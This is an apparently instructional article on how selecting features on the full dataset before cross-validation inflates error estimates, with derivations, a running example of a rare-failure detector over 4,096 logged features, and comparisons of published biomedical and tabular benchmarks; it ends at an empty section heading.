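# Feature selection leakage in cross-validation and the error estimates of rare-failure classifiers

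## What an error estimate for a rare-failure classifier should measure

Cross-validation estimates how well a classifier will perform on new data. An analyst divides the available examples into parts, trains the classifier on all parts but one, scores it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been used once for scoring. Feature selection is the choice, among many measured quantities, of the few that the classifier will use. If the analyst selects features using the whole dataset and cross-validates afterwards, the examples in each scoring part have already influenced the classifier, so the estimated error is usually lower than the error the classifier will have in use.

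Feature selection leakage does the most harm when there are thousands of candidate features but only tens of examples of the event of interest. The classic case comes from genetics. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes gene-expression studies with fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 variables per patient. Data for classifiers that detect rare failures in software, including language models, also tend to have many features and few examples of failure.

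### A log with ten failures

Suppose an operator has logged 1,000 runs of a system, ten of which failed. For each run, the log holds 4,096 numbers, called features. These might be timings and counts or, if the system is a language model, readings of its internal activity. Each run also has a label, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ten failures are the positives, and the other 990 runs are the negatives. The operator wants a classifier, a rule that computes a score from a future run's features and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

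The operator fits this rule on the training data and sets aside other runs, the test data, only for scoring it. With so few failures, the operator may be tempted to skip the distinction, fit the rule on all 1,000 runs and count its mistakes on the same runs.

The number of mistakes a classifier makes on its training examples can be worthless as an error estimate. A linear classifier adds up the features after multiplying each by a weight, so the operator has 4,096 adjustable weights to fit 1,000 labels. Unless the features of some run are an exact weighted sum of the features of other runs, some set of weights will reproduce every label, even if the operator assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A rule with zero training error may therefore detect no failures in the next thousand runs. The effect is milder with fewer features, but it still occurs because the operator counts mistakes on the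 same examples used to fit the rule.

### Five-fold cross-validation, step by step

A permanent test set of 200 runs would fix this, but it would contain only about two failures, and those two could not be used for training. Cross-validation uses every failure for both training and testing, though never in the same round.

1. The operator deals the 1,000 runs at random into five folds of 200. Dealing the failures separately from the other runs gives each fold exactly two failures and 198 negatives. Statisticians call such folds stratified.
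2. In the first round, folds 2 to 5 form the training part, with 800 runs and eight failures. The operator carries out all the steps of building a classifier on these runs alone.
3. The resulting classifier scores the 200 runs of fold 1.
4. The operator discards that classifier, starts afresh and holds out fold 2, then fold 3, and so on.
5. After five rounds each of the 1,000 runs has one score, and it comes from a classifier whose training part did not contain that run. The operator compares these scores with the labels.
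6. For actual service, the operator builds one more classifier from all 1,000 runs.

In symbols, let $D$ be the dataset of $n$ runs, $I_k$ the runs in fold $k$, $D_{-k}$ the dataset without that fold, and $\mathcal{A}$ the steps that turn a dataset into a classifier. With a loss $L$ that is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the estimate of error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in I_k} L\big(y_i,\ \mathcal{A}(D_{-k})(x_i)\big).$$

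The training error has the same formula with $D$ in place of $D_{-k}$. The protection comes entirely from excluding fold $k$, so it fails as soon as anything computed from that fold enters $\mathcal{A}(D_{-k})$ by another route. Five or ten folds are common, and the extreme case, with as many folds as examples, is leave-one-out cross-validation.

### Why accuracy is the wrong score

The formula above averages mistakes, and for rare failures the average is a poor guide. Compare a classifier that never raises an alarm with one that flags seven of the ten failures at the price of 30 false alarms:

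| | Never raises an alarm | Flags some runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Negatives flagged | 0 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 3.0% |

The useless classifier scores highest on accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list this problem among the recurring faults of research that uses machine learning. Four of the 22 critiques they collected object to the choice of measure.

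Two rates measure the classifier's errors better. The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning, is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 7/10. The false alarm rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 30/990. The detection rate is coarse in this example because detecting one more or one fewer failure changes it by ten percentage points, while one more or one fewer false alarm changes the false alarm rate by about a tenth of a point.

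Both rates depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. To judge the scores before choosing a threshold, analysts often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random failure scores above a random negative. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and four negatives score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in seven of the eight possible failure-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie counts as half a pair, so a classifier that gives every run the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. The full log has 10 × 990 = 9,900 such pairs, but they all come from only ten failures.

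None of these three measures depends on how common failures are. This makes them convenient for comparing classifiers, but they don't show an operator what share of alarms will be correct. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with an AUROC of 0.934 that detects 68% of positives and flags 4% of negatives. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, 94% of its alarms are correct. With 100 positives and 1,900 negatives, 47% are correct. At one failure in a hundred runs, as in the operator's log, about 15% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

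### The learning procedure as the thing to estimate

Cross-validation on the log produces five classifiers, none of which goes into service. The cross-validation result describes the learning procedure, which is everything the operator does with the data to arrive at a classifier.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model an analyst has fitted from the average error of models that the same method would produce from many datasets of the same size and origin. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they prove that the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's error, given the feature values. A low estimate therefore does not indicate that the fitted model is better than usual. In their simulation with 100 observations and 20 features, the estimate was closer, in mean squared error,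 to the average error than to the fitted model's error. The proof does not cover classifiers with thousands of features, though statisticians had noted the weak link between the estimate and the individual model's error well before this paper.

Each round also trains on slightly less data than the classifier in service, with 800 runs and eight failures instead of 1,000 runs and ten failures. More training data generally helps, so properly done cross-validation tends to overstate the error somewhat, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out. Feature selection can push the estimate the other way, towards optimism, the amount by which an estimate makes a classifier look better than it is on new data.

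Baygin and colleagues define the procedure broadly. It includes filling in missing values, rescaling features by their observed mean and spread, selecting features, rebalancing the classes, calibrating the scores and setting the alarm threshold. Converting seconds to milliseconds is not part of it, because no run in the log affects the conversion. A software default is part of it if the function computes anything from the sample. To test whether a step belongs, one can imagine deleting fold 1 from the log. If the step's output could change, the operator has to repeat the step inside every round, without the held-out fold.

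### Ways of choosing features

Guyon and Elisseeff give three reasons to select features rather than keep all 4,096: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. The first reason applies to the operator's log because a rule with 20 weights has far less freedom to fit chance patterns in the ten failures than a rule with 4,096.

**Ranking.** A ranking method, or filter, scores each feature separately against the labels and keeps the best, say the top 20. A usual score is the correlation between feature and label,

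$$R(j) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X_j, Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(X_j)\,\mathrm{var}(Y)}}.$$

With labels of 0 and 1, this score has a large magnitude when the feature's average over the ten failures is far from its average over the other runs, relative to its spread. Ranking the features takes only 4,096 small calculations, but it misses features that are useful only in combination. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case in which an example is positive when exactly one of two features is high. The two features together separate the classes easily, although neither is useful alone.

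A wrapper method compares classifiers trained on different subsets of features, so it can find such pairs. It can't try every subset, since 4,096 features have $2^{4096}$ of them, so practical searches are greedy. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the most helpful one, while backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly removes the least helpful. Each step needs a measure of success, often a cross-validation score. A score that has guided the search can't also serve as the final error estimate, so nested cross-validation uses one loop to choose features and another to score the classifier.

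**Penalties.** An embedded method selects features in the course of the fitting itself. The usual device for a linear classifier is to minimise

$$\text{misfit}(w) + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the price of large weights. As $\lambda$ rises, more weights become exactly zero and their features drop out.

Some kinds of feature selection make it easier to leak data by mistake. A penalty selects features as the classifier is fitted, so each round of cross-validation automatically repeats the selection, though not the choice of $\lambda$. A ranking is a separate step, and it is natural to put it near the top of the script, before the folds are created. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding such errors, observes that biomedical researchers often treat filtering as preliminary data cleaning rather than as part of the modelling.

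### Leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as introducing information about the prediction target that the modeller should not legitimately have. Kapoor and Narayanan define it more broadly and distinguish eight types under three headings. One heading covers test sets that do not represent the population of interest, and another covers illegitimate features, such as a record of blood-pressure medication in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The operator's log might contain a similar feature, a field that engineers fill in only after a crash, and cross-validation would not reveal the problem.

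Kapoor and Narayanan's remaining heading, the lack of a clean separation between training and test data, includes feature selection. Here, leakage can be defined more narrowly as any path by which information from the examples used for scoring reaches the classifier being tested. They list four such paths. An analyst may have no test set, preprocess training and test data together, select features on both together, or leave duplicates of the same example in both.

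Full-data selection leaks information from the held-out runs through the choice of features. In the example, the operator ranks all 4,096 features against all 1,000 labels, keeps the top 20, and then splits the runs into folds. Each round correctly trains on 800 runs, but the two failures in the held-out fold have already helped decide which 20 features the classifier receives. Features that match those two failures by chance will make them look easier to detect than new ones. The cross-validation is sound for the final fit on those 20 features, but it leaves out the step that picked them from 4,096, which is where most of the opportunity to fit chance patterns lay.

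Preprocessing steps that don't use the labels can also bias cross-validation. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) cites work by Moscovich and Rosset in which rescaling features, or discarding those that vary little, caused bias when done on the whole dataset. The direction and size of that bias depended on the data and the model. Using the labels to select features on the whole dataset biases the classifier's score upward, because it favours features that agree with the labels used to compute that score.

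## Why choosing features on the full dataset lowers the apparent error

Suppose that all 4,096 features in the operator's log are unrelated to failure. The features are independent of one another, and each follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, for failures and negatives. On new runs, every classifier built from such a log has an AUROC of 0.5, and a threshold that flags 1% of negatives also flags 1% of failures. Unbiased estimates would average to those values, so any better performance in cross-validation is optimism.

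### Chance gaps between failures and negatives

Even a useless feature has a slightly different average in the ten failures than in the 990 negatives. With $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, the gap between the two averages varies around zero with a standard error of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}.$$

In the operator's log the square root is 0.318, so the class means of a useless feature typically differ by about a third of a standard deviation. The failures account for nearly all of this difference, because 1/10 is about a hundred times as large as 1/990.

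Dividing a feature's gap by the standard error gives $z$, which follows the standard normal distribution. Ranking the features by the size of $z$ gives practically the same order as ranking them by their correlation with the label. About 5% of useless features, or about 205 of the 4,096, have a $z$ beyond ±1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) similarly warned in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data* that among thousands of genes that vary at random, many can appear to differ between two classes.

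The operator keeps only the 20 features with the largest gaps, about 0.5% of the 4,096. A standard normal variable lies beyond ±2.81 about that often, so the selected features have $|z|$ of roughly 2.8 or more, with an average of about 3.10. In the log, an average selected feature separates failures from negatives by 3.10 × 0.318 = 0.99 standard deviations, but it does not separate them at all on new runs.

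### Why the held-out folds confirm the gap

The operator now makes the same five folds as before, each with two failures. For a given feature, let $D_k$ be the gap between failures and negatives inside fold $k$. Because the folds have the same composition, the gap in the whole log is the average of the five:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + D_5).$$

Full-data selection picks the features for which $D$ is far from zero. The fold that the operator later holds out supplies a fifth of $D$, and nothing distinguishes it from the other four, so its expected gap equals the gap in the whole log. Fold-internal selection instead ranks features by $D_{-k}$, the gap in the four training folds. The runs in fold $k$ play no part in that ranking, so in pure noise their expected gap is zero, however large the training gap happens to be:

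$$\mathbb{E}[D_k \mid D] = D, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid D_{-k}] = 0.$$

A single feature's gap in a single fold still varies a lot, since the fold has only two failures. For an average selected feature, the gap is 0.99 standard deviations, give or take 0.64. But the classifier combines 20 selected features, and the average of their gaps in one fold is 0.99, give or take 0.14. This average is about seven of its own standard deviations above zero, so the selection looks correct in practically every fold. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* also explain that after selection on all the data, the chosen variables have some correlation with the response in every fold.

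Refitting the classifier in each round doesn't remove the effect. Leaving out one fold typically moves a feature's gap by half a standard error, but the selected features' gaps are at least about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The sign of the gap, which shows whether a high value of the feature indicates failure, is therefore almost always the same in the four training folds as in the whole log, and it tends to be the same in the held-out fold too.

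Leave-one-out cross-validation, with 1,000 folds of one run each, has the same flaw. If a selected feature averages 0.99 standard deviations higher in the failures than in the negatives, each of the ten failures has the failures' average as its expected value, because the ranking treated them all alike. Holding one out changes neither its feature values nor the list of 20 features. More folds reduce only the mild pessimism that comes from smaller training sets.

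According to slides from the US National Cancer Institute, analysts must repeat feature selection for each leave-one-out training set. Kuncheva, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size*, call selecting features on the full dataset "peeking". They expect it to make leave-one-out estimates optimistic, and more so in smaller datasets.

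The operator could also reshuffle the runs and repeat the five-fold cross-validation a hundred times. Every repetition would use the same 20 features, chosen with the same labels, so the average would be steadier but still biased. The small spread between repetitions might even be mistaken for evidence of reliability. Baygin and colleagues point out that repetition only reduces the variation around the wrong target. Their argument concerns a related fault, in which records from one person appear in both the training and test sets.

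This mechanism depends on using the labels to choose features. If the operator had instead kept the 20 features with the largest variance, and each label were an independent coin toss, the labels in the held-out fold would remain unpredictable and the estimated accuracy would average 50%. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) quotes the advice in Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* to leave samples out before any selection or filtering step, except initial screening that ignores the labels. The exemption holds for coin-toss labels, but unsupervised preprocessing can bias cross-validation when features and labels are related.

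### Demonstrations with random labels

The size of the bias follows from adding up the winners. Suppose the classifier reverses the sign of every feature whose gap is negative and then adds up all $m$ kept features with equal weight. The gap between the classes grows in proportion to $m$, but the random spread of the sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. Measured in units of that spread, the two classes in the dataset lie apart by

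$$\delta = \sqrt{m}\;\bar z\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average size of $z$ among the winners. If the classes are equally large and the threshold lies halfway between them, the apparent error is $\Phi(-\delta/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The true error is 50%. The formula is an approximation, since most classifiers learn unequal weights, but it is good enough to check published examples.

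Baygin and colleagues describe a case with 60 examples, 30 of each class, and 10,000 noise features. In the flawed workflow, an analyst ranks the features using all 60 labels, keeps the best 10, 20 or 50, and then cross-validates a linear support vector machine classifier. This gives 56 correct predictions, an accuracy of 93.3%. The corrected workflow uses nested cross-validation, which repeats the ranking and tuning inside each training part. It gives 31 correct predictions, or 51.7%, close to the 30 expected from random guessing.

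Baygin and colleagues constructed these counts by hand as a teaching table, so the counts are not experimental evidence of the bias's size. They seem realistic, though, because the formula gives an accuracy of 93% with 10 features kept, 97% with 20 and 99.8% with 50. The flawed workflow also tunes the classifier on reused data, but the formula gives 93% even without tuning.

University courses use similar examples. In an exercise from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, students start with 50 observations and 5,000 predictors, keep the 25 predictors most correlated with the class, and fit a logistic regression. According to the solution, selecting the predictors outside the cross-validation can produce an error of zero. Stanford's notes, which refer to section 7.10.2 of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, describe 200 people with coin-toss diagnoses and 1,000 random gene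 measurements, of which the analyst keeps 20.

| Example | Cases | Features screened | Features kept | Reported error | Error by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baygin and colleagues | 60 | 10,000 | 10, 20 or 50 | 6.7% (constructed) | 7%, 3% or 0.2% |
| NTNU | 50 | 5,000 | 25 | can be 0% | 1.4% |
| Stanford | 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 3% | 20% |

The formula assumes equal classes throughout. For the Norwegian exercise, an error of 1.4% means less than one mistake in 50 on average, so a result of zero is unsurprising. The Stanford figure of 3% is harder to accept. The 20 features selected from 1,000 have an average $z$ of about 2.66, which with 200 people puts the classes 1.68 standard deviations apart and the error near 20%. Unequal weights would not bring that down to 3%, so the published figure probably belongs to a different design. The direction of the bias given in the notes is correct,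 and the error given there is close to 50% when features are selected inside the folds.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) summarises earlier work on gene selection, including that of Simon and colleagues. When genes were chosen on all the data, the estimated error came close to zero even where the classes did not differ, so cross-validation was little better than scoring a classifier on its own training examples. This is understandable for the equal-weight sum, because once the features and, in effect, their signs are fixed, there is almost nothing left to fit in each round, and excluding a fold from training makes almost no difference.

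Selecting features on the full dataset can also produce a spurious separation between groups in a plot. In *Feature Selection Bias in Classification of High Dimensional Data*, Maindonald (2023) replaced the measurements of 7,129 genes in 31 leukaemia samples with random numbers. The samples belonged to three groups defined by tissue and sex. He plotted the samples using the 15 random features that best separated the groups, and the groups appeared distinct. When he selected features afresh in each fold, the best accuracy was 55%, below the 61% from always guessing the largest group, which had 19 of the 31 samples.

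### Ten, a hundred and a thousand failures

The apparent AUROC also follows from $\delta$ and equals $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' average flags 1% of them, so the apparent detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate is $\Phi(\delta - 2.33)$. The table applies these formulas to the operator's 4,096 noise features, with the best 20 kept and failures held at 1% of runs.

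| Failures | Runs | Gap of an average winner, in standard deviations | $\delta$ | Apparent AUROC | Apparent detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 4.41 | 0.999 | 98% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Truth in every case | | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1% |

With ten failures, an average detection rate of 98% means that the classifier usually appears to catch all ten. The operator would conclude that the problem was solved, although random alarms would work just as well. With a hundred failures, the AUROC of 0.84 is less striking but perhaps more dangerous, because it is what one would expect from a decent classifier. Even with 1,000 failures, the apparent detection rate is three times the true rate.

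The number of rows affects the apparent AUROC far less than the number of failures does. If the operator keeps the ten failures and collects a hundred times as many negatives, for a log of about 100,000 runs, the square root in the formula falls only from 0.318 to 0.316, and the apparent AUROC is still 0.999. If the log instead had 1,000 runs, 500 of them failures, the apparent AUROC would be 0.73.

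The bias also declines slowly as failures accumulate, because the chance gaps are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures. Halving the gaps takes four times as many failures. At a failure rate of 1%, it would take about 6,000 failures to bring the apparent AUROC of pure noise down to 0.55.

### Real signal, correlated features and shorter lists

Real logs are rarely pure noise. Suppose that 20 of the 4,096 features truly differ between failures and negatives, by half a standard deviation each. With ten failures, that difference is only 1.6 standard errors, and a feature needs about 2.8 to be selected. On average, about two of the 20 selected features truly differ, and the other 18 are noise. The apparent AUROC is still 0.999, but the classifier's AUROC on new runs is about 0.56.

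With 100 failures, the same real gap equals five standard errors, and about 18 of the 20 selected features are real. The apparent AUROC of 0.95 is close to the true 0.93, but the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate is still overstated by more, at 47% against a true 40%. Having more failures reduces the overstatement by shrinking the chance gaps and by placing more real features among the 20 selected.

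The operator has to choose among thousands of features with only ten failures, and Kuncheva and colleagues illustrate how hard that ranking is with few examples. They take two features, one that classifies 85% of examples correctly and one that classifies 80%, and calculate how many examples it takes to establish which is better. It takes about 446 if the two features err independently, and 77 if their errors overlap as much as possible. Both figures understate how many examples a reliable ranking needs, because they only bring the expected difference up to the threshold of significance, and about half of all samples of that size would fall short of it.

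Correlation between features usually makes the bias smaller for a simple sum. The $\sqrt{m}$ in the formula assumes that the random variation of the 20 selected features partly cancels out. If every pair of them has a correlation of 0.5 after their signs are aligned, much less cancels, and with ten failures $\delta$ falls from 4.41 to 1.36. The apparent AUROC is then 0.83. It would probably be even lower, because correlated features offer fewer independent chances of a large gap, which tends to reduce $\bar z$ too. The apparent AUROC also varies more between datasets, because a chance gap in one feature tends to come with similar gaps in the features correlated with it. A classifier that learns unequal weights can recover some of the separation by using differences between correlated features, so correlation does not reliably protect against the bias.

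Screening fewer features reduces the bias only slowly. If the operator chooses the best 20 from 200 candidates instead of 4,096, $\bar z$ falls from 3.10 to 2.05. With ten failures, the apparent AUROC is still 0.98 and the apparent detection rate 72%. With 100 failures, the AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.74. Screening a hundred times as many candidates as 4,096 would raise $\bar z$ only to about 4.3, because the tails of the normal distribution thin out quickly. The selection bias disappears when there are no more candidates than features to keep, because the labels are then not used to choose features before the data are split into folds, and each round can learn the signs and weights from its own training part.

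Choosing the best of several language model layers for a probe, or tuning a classifier, also lowers the apparent error, though less than a search over thousands of features does. Varma and Simon isolated the effect of tuning in at least 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 40 samples and 6,000 noise features. For a support vector machine, they chose three features afresh in every leave-one-out round, so the selection leaked nothing. They then tried a grid of values for two settings, and the lowest error on the grid averaged 41.7%, against a true error of 50%. For another classifier, with a single tuned setting, the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error averaged 37.8%. Choosing the three features once, on all 40 samples, would have given an apparent error of about 16% before any tuning, according to the formula.

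## How large the bias is on real data

When labels are random, an analyst knows the true error in advance, so any better score is optimism. Real data contain an unknown amount of signal, so researchers estimate the bias by running a procedure on the same data twice, once with full-data selection and once with fold-internal selection, and comparing the scores. The gap is only a rough estimate of the optimism, because the fold-internal score is based on the same few examples and tends to be slightly pessimistic. In the comparisons below that use AUROC, the gap ranges from about 0.001 to nearly 0.29.

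### Thousands of features and few people

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, found the widest gap in blood data from 59 people, 40 with Parkinson's disease and 19 without, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. They ranked the measurements by how strongly each differed between patients and controls, kept the best 50, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights. With the same folds and model, ranking on all 59 people gave an AUROC of 0.998, while ranking only on the training part of each fold gave 0.711. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.963 and 0.747. When they kept 1,000 measurements instead of 50, the gaps were 0.20 for the regression and 0.18 for the forest.

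With so few people, the gap of 0.287 is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 0.096 to 0.477. The score of 0.998 is also uninformative about Parkinson's disease because, by the formula in the previous section, selecting the best 50 of 22,277 independent, useless features would give an apparent AUROC of practically 1 in a sample of 59 people.

The fold-internal score suggests that the genes carry some information about the disease, but it may also reflect when participants joined the study. Datta and Miranda Soberanis inferred from file names that they had joined in two waves, one of which contained 22 patients and a single control. Gene activity distinguished the waves even among patients alone, with an AUROC of 0.906, so a classifier could score well by detecting the wave, even with fold-internal selection. In the 36 people from the balanced wave, a classifier still reached 0.838, so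 the wave probably doesn't explain the whole result.

*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared feature selection on the full data with selection inside each fold. It used ten public datasets from radiomics, a field that computes hundreds or thousands of numerical features from medical scans. The experiment combined seven selection methods with six classifiers and a constant baseline, kept between 1 and 32 features, and used ten-fold cross-validation. Demircioğlu then compared the best AUROC from each approach. Choosing the best of many models adds some optimism to both figures.

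In the table, the last column divides the gap by the distance between the fold-internal AUROC and a perfect score of 1.

| Cancer | Patients | Features per patient | Full-data AUROC | Fold-internal AUROC | Gap | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 100 | 71 | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 100% |
| Glioma | 51 | 7.8 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.107 | 79% |
| Lung | 183 | 5.5 | 0.770 | 0.621 | 0.149 | 39% |
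| Head and neck | 273 | 4.8 | 0.765 | 0.678 | 0.086 | 27% |
| Lung | 211 | 4.8 | 0.855 | 0.725 | 0.130 | 47% |
| Lung | 293 | 3.4 | 0.765 | 0.636 | 0.130 | 35% |
| Lung | 91 | 2.7 | 0.872 | 0.811 | 0.061 | 32% |
| Thyroid | 768 | 1.2 | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.067 | 18% |
| Prostate | 260 | 1.0 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.020 | 57% |
| Lung | 262 | 0.4 | 0.687 | 0.646 | 0.041 | 12% |

All ten gaps are positive, although the two for the lung datasets with 91 and 262 patients could be due to chance. Demircioğlu found that the gap shrank as the number of patients per feature rose, with a correlation of −0.72. The raw gaps are not fully comparable because the gap cannot be large when the fold-internal score is already high. In the prostate dataset with 100 patients, full-data selection reached a perfect score, so the gap of 0.146 was the largest possible. The other prostate dataset has the smallest gap, 0.020,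 but its gap could not have exceeded 0.035.

Demircioğlu had no independent patients to check either score against, but the original publications offer a partial check. The originally reported AUROC was 0.88 for the prostate dataset with 100 patients and 0.66 for the lung datasets with 183 and 293 patients. Both figures are much closer to the fold-internal scores than to the full-data ones.

The strength of the real signal matters as well, and one study varied it while keeping nearly everything else the same. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted three outcomes from brain scans that record how strongly the activity of different regions is connected. They kept the 5% of connections most useful for the outcome, fitted a linear model with a penalty, and scored it by the correlation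 between predicted and actual values. One of their datasets, with 424 to 605 participants depending on the outcome, gave these median results over 100 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation:

| Outcome | Correlation with fold-internal selection | Increase from full-data selection |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Matrix reasoning (a puzzle test) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.47 |

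With the clean procedure, the model could not predict attention problems, but after full-data selection it appeared to predict them moderately well, with a correlation of 0.48. Across four datasets, the leak raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest dataset, with nearly 8,000 participants, was the least affected. The leak also changed the model's weights, and therefore what the model appeared to have learned about the brain. Depending on the dataset and the outcome, the median correlation between the weights from full-data selection and those from the clean procedure was only 0.39 to 0.72.

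### Small averages on ordinary datasets

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found a much smaller bias. Roth collected 2,047 datasets for two-class prediction, with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features, and compared leaky with clean five-fold cross-validation for many kinds of leakage, but tested feature selection on only a fraction of the datasets. In 72 datasets with fewer features than rows, selecting features before the split raised the AUROC by 0.001 on average. In 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it raised the AUROC by 0.018, and by up to 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows. The two groups may overlap, since a dataset with one feature for every two rows fits both, and Roth has not yet released the raw results.

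Roth concludes that on ordinary tabular datasets other mistakes matter more, such as picking the best of ten model configurations by its test score, which added 0.040. That ranking is reasonable for datasets with 18 features and 1,901 rows, but it provides little evidence about datasets with thousands of features.

Sharma's benchmark in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* gives a similar average with a different method. Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of random noise to each of six public and two synthetic datasets, then kept the 25 features that best separated the classes. Sharma scored three types of classifier on five random splits into 75% training and 25% test data. Selecting features on the whole dataset raised the AUROC by an average of 1.93 percentage points (0.019), with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 3.39 points.

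The size of the bias varied across datasets. The breast cancer dataset has 30 original features, enough to fill all 25 places in the selection, and its AUROC did not change. The iris dataset has 150 flowers and only four original features, so at least 21 of the selected features had to be noise, and its AUROC rose by 4.94 points. A dataset on extramarital affairs has eight original features, so at least 17 of the selected features had to be noise. But with 6,366 examples, chance differences between the classes are tiny, and its AUROC rose by only 0.35 points.

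### What makes the gap large or small

The formula from the previous section predicts much of the difference between these results, so they don't contradict one another. If an analyst keeps the best nine of 18 useless features in a dataset of Roth's median size with two equal classes, the formula gives an apparent AUROC of about 0.55, compared with practically 1 for the Parkinson's data. Even 0.55 is probably too high, since in each round of cross-validation the classifier would still learn the direction of the weak gaps between the classes from only that round's training part.

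The ratio of features to examples can mislead when one class is rare. The operator's log has 4,096 features and 1,000 runs, or about four features per run, which would place it near the middle of the radiomics datasets. But its ten failures make chance gaps as large as they would be in a balanced dataset of about 40 examples. Counted that way, the log has about 100 features per example, more than any dataset in the table. In the datasets of Datta and Miranda Soberanis, Demircioğlu and Sharma, the smaller class made up at least 24% of the examples, so none of their results directly measures the bias at a 1% failure rate, and the estimate for the log depends on the formula.

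Real signal reduces the gap in two ways. Informative features take places that noise would otherwise fill, as in the breast cancer data. Even when noise features are selected, they add little to a classifier that already separates the classes well. Suppose the real signal separates the classes by $\delta_{\text{real}}$ and the chance gaps by $\delta_{\text{chance}}$, both in standard deviations. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed and a linear classifier weights them in the best way, the combined separation is

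$$\delta = \sqrt{\delta_{\text{real}}^2 + \delta_{\text{chance}}^2}.$$

Chance gaps worth one standard deviation then have very different effects:

| AUROC from real signal alone | Apparent AUROC with chance gaps added | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.004 |

In practice the gap is often wider, because selecting features within each fold still lets in some useless ones, which lower the classifier's score on held-out examples. The calculation still explains why the leak inflated the score so much more for attention problems than for age. It also means the bias is greatest where the classifier predicts least well, so full-data selection can make a worthless classifier look about as good as a useful one.

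Correlation between features reduces the bias, whereas a long list of candidates increases it. For the lung dataset with 183 patients, the formula gives an apparent AUROC of 0.95 when 32 features are selected from 1,004 independent, useless ones. Selecting features on the full dataset gave only 0.77, even though the dataset may also contain some real signal. Radiomics features are highly correlated, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

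The type of model has a smaller influence. In Sharma's benchmark, full-data selection added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbor classifier, but only 0.74 points for random forests. Sharma suggests that a forest can give little weight to irrelevant features. That offers little protection when there are thousands of candidates, since the forest in the Parkinson's experiment still gained 0.217. In the radiomics experiment, the choice of selection method mattered more than the choice of classifier. The lasso, which selects features by penalizing the weights, tended to produce large gaps. This shows that an embedded method can also leak if an analyst runs it on all the data and then passes on only the surviving features. A method that repeatedly discards the weakest features of a support vector machine produced smaller gaps. With a random forest, its gap averaged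 about zero but was 0.07 on the prostate dataset with 100 patients.

Whether a step uses the labels makes a clear difference, even when little else about the task changes. Analysts have to convert a category such as a postcode to a number before a classifier can use it. They can assign an arbitrary code, which ignores the labels, or use target encoding, which replaces the category with the average label of its examples. When Roth computed the conversion on the whole dataset, arbitrary codes changed the AUROC of logistic regression by 0.0006 on average, and target encoding raised it by 0.021. The two averages come from somewhat different collections of datasets.

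Sharma applied target encoding to a randomly assigned category, which could not help on new data. The AUROC of logistic regression rose by 5.87 points with about two examples per category and by 0.61 points with about 50. A held-out example's own label supplies roughly half of its encoded value in a category of two, and about a fiftieth in a category of 50.

### Preprocessing that ignores the labels

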